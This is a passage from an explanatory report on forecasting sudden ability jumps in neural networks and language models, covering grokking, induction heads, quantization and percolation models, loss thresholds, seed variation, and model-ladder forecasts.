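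The training loss would show no sign of the circuit during the 8,000 passes in which it formed. Restricted loss would show the change, but calculating it requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the network's weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The total size of the weights fell smoothly during circuit formation, and anyone can measure it, but it doesn't indicate what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

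Progress measures also need adjusting to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that a measure of how few frequencies dominate works well for modular addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure, based on the balance between sines and cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyzes two-layer networks, also divides grokking into three stages and finds that weight decay prunes the unneeded frequencies. It describes the finished network as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

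### Is grokking a special case?

The long delay can also occur without a circuit like this one, or even a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also produced it by adding irrelevant inputs to the data.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They explain grokking by the total size of the network's weights. When plotted against weight size, training loss is shaped like an L and test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data but do badly on test data until weight decay slowly shrinks the weights to a size where test loss is low.

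A long delay between memorising and generalising depends partly on the training settings and also on showing the network the same examples many times. Language models see most of their text only once or a few times, and Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that explanations of grokking that rely on a memorisation phase are unlikely to apply to such training.

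Abrupt improvement may occur in more settings than delayed generalization does. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough data, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, but both still dropped sharply partway through training.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

The best-studied jump in actual language models involves attention heads, which are components that copy information from relevant earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head finds those positions by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one.

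*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies a pair of attention heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley", and the first token of the surname is "D". The first head, called a previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "D" records that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses that record to find "D" and makes it more probable as the next token. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

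Olsson and colleagues tracked in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, in 34 transformers during training. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached around 0.4 by about 5 billion, and then stayed roughly constant. It was about the same for models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads also formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

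The models' mistakes changed in a way consistent with how the pair of heads works. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, models got much better during the transition at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed the two earlier uses of "Mrs".

A third factor could cause both changes. For instance, the models might have learned at that point to pass information between layers, which would help many other mechanisms too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it, which lets a single head do what normally takes a pair. One-layer models, which had never formed induction heads or shown the jump, improved with this change, and deeper models improved earlier than before.

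Disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning, which is strong evidence that these heads produce most of it in those models. Olsson and colleagues did not run the same test on their largest models and had only about 15 training snapshots for them, so their evidence there is weaker. New mechanisms could also form after the jump even if the in-context learning score stays constant, because the model's predictions at the 50th token keep improving, which makes it harder for later predictions to keep the same lead over them.

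The two heads depend on each other, much as the two parameters in the simplest deep linear network do, because copying improves only when the first head adds information and the second uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that previous-token heads form first. If that order is reliable, their formation would be a precursor of the jump. Olsson and colleagues' score for induction heads is less useful as a warning because it rose in the same training window as the ability.

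This jump is unusual because it is visible in the total loss, as a small bump in the same window. The bump is the only place where the loss curve gets steeper instead of flatter. Repetition is so common in text that the new ability improves predictions throughout the text. Olsson and colleagues note that arithmetic, by contrast, would have a tiny effect on the curve.

### A smooth loss from abrupt skills

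If most abilities affect only a small part of the text, a smooth loss curve could be the sum of very many jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) develop this idea mathematically in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a particular fact or carrying out a particular algorithm. In their model, a network has either learned a skill or not, and it first learns the skills that most often help to predict text. The kth most useful skill helps with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

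Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining skills. That sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a/a. The removable loss therefore falls roughly as n^−a, a power law of the same form as the terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

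When a = 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss, because 4^−0.5 is one half. The table shows the individual steps becoming too small to see.

| Skills learned | Share of removable loss that remains | Fraction of the remainder that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | about 1 in 200 |
| 400 | 3.8% | about 1 in 800 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | about 1 in 3,200 |

In the model, if each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many skills, and the loss falls as a power of network size. If a network needs to see some minimum number of examples before it learns a skill, rarer skills need more data. With a = 0.5, the 400th skill needs eight times as much data as the 100th. Michaud and colleagues suggest that anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could therefore forecast when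 a network will learn it.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" first tested its theory on data designed to fit it. The network receives a row of 100 bits (ones and zeros) and a code that selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three relevant bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing two of the three gives no information about the answer, so the network has to use all three. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

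This shows that smooth loss curves can come from skills learned abruptly, but not that they do in language models. To examine real text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which the theory explains as several skills contributing to the prediction. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

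Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills themselves by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, based on how the loss fell with model size, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result supports the theory only weakly, because a fairly wide range of exponents would have counted as agreement.

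The predicted figure comes from a = 0.083, far below the 0.5 in the table. At that value, a network would need over 4,000 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Since the model's predictions improve gradually on most tokens, it might be simpler to assume the underlying process is gradual too. They also treat skills as independent, although some probably build on others.

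### Why each skill follows an S-shaped curve

The quantization model assumes that skills form abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) explain why in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using a similar set of subtasks. They give each skill its own pair of parameters, whose product is the skill's strength. This strength follows the same S-shaped curve as an association in a deep linear network, but it rises faster for skills that appear more often in the data.

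The time a skill takes to appear is inversely proportional to its frequency. With a = 0.6, as in one experiment, the second most common skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

The simple model has each skill built in, but real networks have to discover which bits matter, so Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a two-layer network learning a single skill. They then used that constant to predict when a network would learn each of five skills, and the predictions were close. They did the same for the amount of data and network size, finding that a skill needed about 800 examples and about 4 hidden neurons. The time each skill took to appear in a transformer also followed the predicted power law.

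The predictions had some systematic errors. The two-layer network took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because its neurons learned at different speeds. Its skills also appeared more abruptly than predicted as the amount of data grew, perhaps because the network treated a rare skill as noise when it had only a few examples.

This forecast predicts several jumps from measurements of one, but it relies on information that language model developers don't have. Nam and colleagues chose the skills, made them equally difficult, and knew their exact frequencies. In a language model, a common but difficult skill might appear after a rarer and easier one.

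In this model, each jump occurs because the two layers multiply each other within a skill. Skills don't affect one another, and summing them makes the total smooth. Nam and colleagues say the model can't represent complex interactions between skills.

### Jumps from the structure of the data

Lubana and colleagues study a case in which many small pieces of knowledge support one another. They created an artificial language with a grammar, which determines the order of the parts of speech, and "type constraints", which determine the properties each thing can have. For instance, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. They trained transformers on sentences in this language and on simple reasoning tasks about those sentences. As the networks saw more data, their performance on several tasks rose suddenly around the points when they learned the grammar and the type constraints.

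Lubana and colleagues build this into their definition of emergence, which requires that several tasks improve nonlinearly at the same time and that the network acquire a structure in the data that helps with them. Skills that depend on a common structure have a reason to appear together, so a simultaneous jump can suggest interaction without anyone inspecting the network's internals. It isn't conclusive, because Michaud and colleagues' model also allows independent skills to appear together if they have similar frequencies.

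Lubana and colleagues explain the timing by comparing the learning of type constraints to percolation, in which clusters in a random network suddenly join up. The points in this network are things and properties, and each thing–property pair that the model learns is a link. Someone who has read about a tall man, a tall woman and a woman walking has a chain of links from "man" to "walking", and can guess that men walk too. Such chains become common only when the number of links passes a critical value and one large cluster forms.

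In the standard random version of such a network, with m things and n properties, the critical number of links is the square root of mn. For 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, that is 2,000 of the 4 million possible pairs. With four times as many properties, the critical number doubles to 4,000. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many things and properties the data contains, and how many pairs the model has learned. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the jump moves when they change the structure of the data, though they say only that such a theory is possible "at times".

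The last link to form before the jump may be no different from the earlier ones, and its large effect comes from the links already in place. This differs from the quantization model, where the jump comes from a rare skill that the network learns after more common ones.

### Recent evidence from small language models

Averaging could also hide jumps within a single training run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits changes in the loss by the directions in which the parameters move, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways. On artificial arithmetic and English text, some groups corresponded to recognisable breakthroughs, which Kangaslahti and colleagues argue occur frequently throughout training. This supports the idea that smooth averages hide abrupt changes in real text. But POLCA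 analyses changes that have already happened, so it does not give advance warning of breakthroughs.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump in a small model (3.6 million parameters) trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They counted the correct and incorrect words in its output, measured average word length, and compared the statistics of the word counts with those expected from independent random events. Several of these measures changed abruptly at about the same point early in training, when the output turned from fragments into words. The loss curves showed no obvious change at that point.

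Hong and Hong argue that measures of this kind avoid the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, but a word is correct only if every letter is. The share of correct words can therefore jump while accuracy on single letters improves gradually. Measures based on the same words would tend to change together for the same reason. Without an intervention like Olsson and colleagues' changed architecture, the result doesn't show that the network reorganised itself. The result also comes from one small model trained on one small body of text.

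### Which measurements would predict the jumps?

| Jump | What interacts | What would help to predict its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Layers that use the same frequencies | Share of the table used for training, amount of weight decay and, later, the strength of the circuit |
| Continuing repeated text | Two heads in different layers | Number of training tokens and the strength of the previous-token head |
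| Odd-or-even subtasks | Two layers, separately for each skill | How often the skill appears in the data |
| Type constraints | Links between things and properties | Number of things and properties, and of pairs learned |

The average loss does not measure any of these quantities. Suppose one skill affects 4% of tokens and four others affect 1% each. Each skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies. A network that lacks only the common skill then has the same average loss as one that lacks only the four rare ones, although the two networks have different jumps ahead. An average over known pairs of things and properties is the same whether the pairs form one large cluster or hundreds of small ones. In modular addition, the training loss is already close to zero before the circuit forms.

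The measurements in the table are harder to obtain for a large language model. A developer could estimate how often three-digit addition helps the model predict text by searching the training data for written sums, but this could miss the totals on receipts and in company accounts, where the same skill helps and there may be no plus sign. If addition consists of several skills, such as adding a column and carrying, each has its own frequency, and some may also help with other tasks.

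## Does training loss determine what a model can do?

Pretraining loss is far easier to measure than quantities such as how often a skill appears in the training data. If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a forecaster could skip the harder measurements. They could find the loss at which an ability appears, then use a scaling law to estimate which models will reach that loss.

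### One curve for models of every size

The best evidence for this idea comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 benchmarks, six in each language, covering factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematical word problems.

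The copies of all three models fell on a single curve for each benchmark when their scores were plotted against loss, but the models followed separate curves on most benchmarks when compute was used instead. At the same loss, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave much the same result. So did published figures for two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, except that the largest LLaMA model did worse early in training than smaller ones with the same loss.

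On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, a set of word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues had defined emergence by model size. The new definition can explain the old one, because with a fixed amount of data, larger models have lower losses, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size.

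All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues show that it can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose a test has four options per question and each is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows some ability to identify correct answers, and the models passed that mark at the same loss of about 2.2.

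Four benchmarks share a threshold, which is less surprising given that two of them contain the same kind of word problem in different languages and the other two are both multiple-choice exams. Scores also climb gradually after the model reaches a loss of 2.2, so the curve bends there rather than jumps.

The threshold would have been hard to foresee from short training runs. The 28 additional models each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same threshold as the 32-billion-parameter one, with about an eighteenth of the compute. If loss determines ability, a developer could find thresholds with relatively little compute by training a small model for a very long time.

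### The same thresholds in a small artificial task

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a task with a known best solution. Each sequence is a list of points in five-dimensional space and has its own fixed rule, a rotation or reflection, that turns each point into the next. The network sees pieces of several sequences spliced together, with a label before each piece. When a label appears a second time, the network has to continue that label's sequence.

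This takes two abilities. To predict the first point after the label, the network must use the label to recall the right sequence. From the second point on, it can instead recognise the sequence from the point it has just seen.

The researchers trained networks of four sizes, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Larger networks acquired both abilities after fewer training examples, but the networks acquired each ability at nearly the same loss on new sequences. They began to predict the second point at a loss slightly above 0.1 and the first point at about 0.065. The main exception was the smallest network, which in one version of the test learned to predict the first point at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. The researchers measured performance by squared error, which has no cutoff, so the scoring rule did not create the changes in performance.

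The two abilities depend on different parts of the network. For each ability, Daniels and colleagues removed as many internal connections as they could from one trained network while keeping that ability mostly intact. Of the 32,936 connections, 200 remained for the first ability and 40 for the second, with no overlap.

The loss therefore seems to track how far a network has progressed in its learning, without measuring either mechanism. Networks that learn the same things in the same order will have the same loss when they reach a given ability. On this reading, a loss threshold stops predicting the ability whenever something changes that order.

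The threshold at which an ability appears also depends on the prompt. Daniels and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during training. The task was to translate from Spanish to English, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the prompt labeled the languages "X" and "Y", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When the labels were "Spanish" and "English", the first token was no harder than the second. Both tests used the same saved copies, so the training losses were also the same.

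### When the data or the architecture changes

Researchers can compare the losses of models trained on different data only if they measure them on the same text, called a validation text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows how much the choice of that text matters. It uses results from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection.

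On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups of models followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better, even with a worse loss. This is presumably because RedPajama contains more code, which improves a model's predictions of code without helping it much with common sense. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, which group seemed to be ahead depended on the validation text.

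Lourie and colleagues also counted how often a simple formula describes the relation between loss and score. A typical formula is

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts the validation text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study, only 18, or 39%, followed such a formula closely. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

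The 39% shouldn't be read as the share of tasks on which loss determines ability. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the MMLU curve stays flat and then climbs, so it would count as irregular even though all their models followed it. A forecaster would still struggle to extrapolate such a curve from its flat part. Noisy tasks and tasks with no trend are better evidence that loss doesn't determine ability, but even these patterns can result from a small test or a narrow range of models.

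The experimental setup also affected the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks used both by Gadre and colleagues and in a second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. The trends differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which gave the models more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared across the first study's wider range of models but not in the second study, where the models' losses were too similar. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove some of these problems.

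None of this directly contradicts Du and colleagues, who kept the data and tokens fixed and warn that losses from different training texts aren't comparable. But a developer who changes the data for each generation of models can't assume that the last generation's threshold still applies.

Earlier work had found that models with equal loss can perform differently even when trained on the same text. According to Du and colleagues' summary, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Hong Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined how model size and training algorithm affect performance after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. As its title indicates, some models performed better than others with the same pre-training loss. Yi Tay and colleagues found a similar difference between standard transformers and Switch Transformers, which have a different architecture.

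Du and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues' theory covers only models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. They add that both studies concern fine-tuned models, while their own concerns models that receive only a prompt. This is a fair defence of their result, but it does little to help forecast the abilities of a commercial model, which goes through post-training before release.

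### The same recipe with a different seed

Training runs with the same data, architecture and size can still differ in their random seed. Zhao and colleagues, whose runs split into two clusters on long sums, found the same split in an experiment on English grammar. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog does chase the cats that do run" into "Does the dog chase the cats that do run?" A network can get this right by moving the first "does" or "do", or by moving the one that belongs to the main verb. The second rule is correct English, but both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data.

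The rules disagree about a sentence such as "The dog that doesn't bark does run", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't the dog that bark does run?" On such sentences, a network that uses the correct rule scores nearly 100% and one that uses the first rule scores nearly 0%. For several mixtures of training sentences, the scores of 80 runs that differed only in their seeds clustered near both extremes. You can't tell which rule a network has learned from its loss on questions like those in training, because both rules fit those questions equally well.

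In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with partly reset Qwen models, the 80 runs' losses on MMLU questions fell into clusters, but their training losses formed a distribution with a single smooth peak. This suggests that training loss does not determine what a model can do, but it is not conclusive, because the successful runs could all be ones with lower training losses. Even if they were, a forecaster would need to predict the loss more precisely than it varies between seeds, and a scaling law gives the same prediction for every seed.

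Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ordinary pretraining runs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and up to 154 saved copies of the model from each run. They say an ability has emerged in a run if the final model's most probable next token for a given prompt is the correct one. The "point of emergence" is the earliest time in training when the model's most probable token is correct, which they estimate as the midpoint between the first successful copy and the one before it.

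In one task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last item, which the model had to supply. All ten runs with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but only some runs at smaller sizes did. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In a harder task, the model had to work out that if John and Mary are at a shop and John gives away a drink, the drink goes to Mary. Most runs with around 124 million parameters could not do this.

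Checking whether the most probable token is correct is an all-or-nothing test, so the test alone could create a jump. But the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Most copies were 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looked. The main results also come from one prompt per task, and the ability appeared at different times for different prompts.

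### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues trace the jumps to changes in which positions the attention heads attend to. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first copy with an ability and imposed them on the copy just before it, leaving the rest unchanged. This recovered most of the missing ability. In the repetition task, one of the heads attended to the previous token and another to the item to be copied, like the pair that Olsson and colleagues found.

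The useful patterns are "sparse", meaning that a head has to attend to a few positions and ignore the rest. To find out why these are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on rows of 16 random bits followed by 16 answers. Each answer was an odd-or-even subtask on three of the bits, like those Michaud and colleagues used. The loss stayed flat for long periods, and each drop came when the network learned one of the answers.

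With 32 bits, the networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. This may be because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one bit and one way to choose them all. Nudging the heads towards the right positions let networks learn the 16-bit task almost at once, so the difficulty was in finding the relevant bits rather than in the calculation. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately.

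This experiment gives a clean example of networks that have the same loss but different abilities. Networks trained from different seeds learned the 16 answers in different orders. A network assigns 50% probability to each option for an answer it hasn't learned, so every unlearned answer adds the same amount to the loss. Two networks that have each learned eight answers therefore have the same loss, even though they may have learned different sets of eight.

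The evidence from real text is less direct. Baherwani and colleagues do not give the pretraining loss of each Pythia seed, so their results can't show that runs with exactly equal losses differed in ability. They also tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

### Smooth averages and sudden runs

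The average over many seeds can rise smoothly while the most common result jumps, as in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The figures in the table are invented, with each successful run scoring 90% and each failed run scoring zero.

| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 41% | 0% |
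| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see scores jump from zero to 90%, and might conclude that the ability needs a model of size 8. With different seeds, they could see the jump at size 2, or see scores go up, down and up again. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped as the network grew with one seed and rose almost in a straight line with another, although the training data and settings were the same.

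The average score across runs can also jump between model sizes when a particular series of models does not. If successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90% between two sizes, the average rises from 9% to 81%. But a researcher whose two models both happen to succeed will see no change. This can happen because each size is a separate network. During training, each curve follows a single network, so the average can't rise faster than the fastest run, and a sharp rise in the average means that many runs improved at about the same time.

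An average can fall even while successful runs get better. When Zhao and colleagues widened their networks for the counting task, the average score first dropped because fewer runs succeeded, then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout.

Training many seeds can also reveal an ability at a smaller model size. In the addition task, successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. In the counting task, one-layer networks never succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide they were. An ability can therefore have a real minimum size that is well below the size at which a single series of models seems to acquire it.

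### What a forecaster has to add

Models with the same training loss can differ both in their current abilities and in their abilities after further training, so the loss is not a sufficient description under the coarse-graining test.

The failure over later abilities is partly easy to fix. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.13 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 3 trillion tokens, and also for one with 32 billion parameters after about 110 billion tokens. After 3 trillion more tokens each, the formula gives 2.11 for the small model and 1.93 for the large one. If an ability appeared at a loss of 2.0, only the large model would acquire it. Adding the model's size and the amount of training to come would deal with this case. The other additions are harder to use:

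| What can differ at the same loss | Example | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | C4 and RedPajama models on tests of common sense and reading | The data mixture, and a validation text close to the task |
| Architecture | Standard and Switch Transformers after fine-tuning | Tests of earlier models with the same architecture |
| Seed | Networks that learned different grammar rules | Results from many seeds, or measurements inside the network |

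Architecture can also change the order of learning. Baherwani and colleagues tried MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned weights that combine positions in the same way for every input. It learned the task with random bits about ten times as fast as a transformer, but did worse on a task in which each answer depended on neighbouring positions. Models that learn skills in different orders will reach a given loss with different abilities.

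The most likely reason that all of Du and colleagues' models followed the same curves is that their benchmarks average over many skills. Suppose a test draws equally on 100 equally common skills, and two models have each learned 60 of them. Both models score 60% and have the same loss, even if they learned different sets of 60. On a test of just one of those skills, one model could score 100% and the other zero.

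Loss therefore predicts broad benchmark scores well among models with the same data, tokens and architecture, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model has a particular ability. For example, finding software vulnerabilities draws on many skills, and if one required skill is rare, a model that has it could be dangerous while another with the same loss is not.

A developer chooses the model's size, data and architecture before training, so a forecast can use them. The random seed is also known in advance, but nobody can tell from the seed alone which skills the run will learn. Measurements inside the network could show this only after training starts. A forecast made before training therefore has to be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the finished model will have a given ability.

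Estimating that probability takes many runs. If all ten seeds at some size succeed, as they did for the larger Pythia models on the repetition task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. The reasoning is the same as for a model that scores zero on a small test. With 80 successes in 80 runs, the upper limit would fall to about 4%. Zhao and colleagues note that training many seeds of a large model is prohibitively expensive, so the estimate has to come from smaller models, which usually succeed less often.

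## Can small models show that a jump is coming in larger ones?

Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models", which leaves open the possibility of other methods. Researchers have since tried extrapolating measures other than ordinary test scores, such as small models' loss on the correct answers, the number of attempts they need to succeed once, or their scores after extra training. Some of these forecasts have been accurate, mostly over short ranges, and all of them relied on some sign of the ability in the smaller models.

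### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

The most common method is to train several small models and fit two curves to the results. The first is a scaling law that relates loss to model size and amount of data. The second relates accuracy to loss, and is the missing bridge law. To predict a large model's accuracy, a forecaster uses the scaling law to estimate its loss from its planned size and data, then uses the second curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

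The curve is usually S-shaped. Weak models guess, so it is flat at the level of chance. Strong models get nearly everything right, so it is flat again near 100%, with a rise in between. If the rise is steep, small errors in the loss become large errors in accuracy. Take this invented curve, where L is the loss:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−50(2.0 − L)))

Accuracy is 50% at a loss of 2.0, 73% at 1.98, and 27% at 2.02. A forecaster who predicts a loss of 2.0 and is right to within 1% can therefore say only that the model will get between a quarter and three quarters of the questions right. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss difference of 0.02 between models with roughly 76 billion and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. So the forecaster could also be wrong by a factor of two about the size at which a model gets half the questions right.

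The same error in predicted loss has little effect after the jump. If the predicted loss is 1.9, accuracy will be between 98.2% and 99.8%. Two-step forecasts are therefore least reliable for models in the middle of a jump.

They are also unreliable if all the small models are still on the flat part of the curve. Suppose we replace 50 with 25 and 2.0 with 1.9 in the invented formula. Both curves give an accuracy of 0.7% at a loss of 2.1 and less than 0.1% at a loss of 2.2, so a test with a few hundred questions couldn't distinguish them. Yet at a loss of 2.0, one gives 50% and the other 8%.

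### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method on OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For their "ladder" of 16 small training runs, they trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of data each. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two large models combined.

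For each benchmark, they measured the loss on the correct answers alone, divided by the length of the answers, rather than the average loss over all text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with new constants for each benchmark, fitted this "task loss" well. They then took the points for each S-shaped curve from about 1,400 saved copies of the ladder models. Meta's researchers had used a similar method for Llama 3, on a single benchmark.

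On four of the eight benchmarks, the predictions were within about two percentage points for both large models. The errors were 0.6 and 0.3 points on MMLU, but 10.4 and 11.1 points on ARC Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts for the large models tended to be worse on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's task loss varied more from one checkpoint to the next. Forecasters can use this variation as a warning sign because they can measure it before training the large model.

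The ladder also predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks to within three points, using 0.45% of that model's compute. Shrinking the ladder from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

These results are less relevant to jumps than they may seem, because the curves were gentle. A 1% error in the loss changes accuracy by 23 points in the invented example, but by less than two points on HellaSwag, which had the steepest of the eight curves. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a different loss that takes the wrong answers into account, some curves became much steeper. On PIQA, a test with two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. There, a 0.6% error in the predicted loss contributed to a 2.9% error in accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a 4.7% error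 in the loss led to a 19.5% error in accuracy.

The benchmark scores rose gradually partly because of the format. Bhagia and colleagues calculated the loss on the text of each option and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model replies with a letter. Small models only guess in that format, and the ladder did not help predict how larger models would perform in it.

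The large models' letter scores did jump during training. They stayed at chance until about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion one, then rose rapidly at almost the same time on every benchmark. This suggests the models learned to answer by letter, since they are unlikely to have learned eight subjects at once. By the 6ND rule, each model had used about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 operations by then. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21, so the ladder runs may have been too small to show the jump. Bhagia and colleagues could predict the final MMLU letter scores to within 0.4 points, but only by using copies of the large models saved after the jump, a quarter to half of the way through training.

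### More recent forecasting methods

Later studies differ on whether predicting accuracy requires the intermediate loss. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and training data, their average error was over 30 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that direct prediction works if the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, a simple power law in training compute described the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

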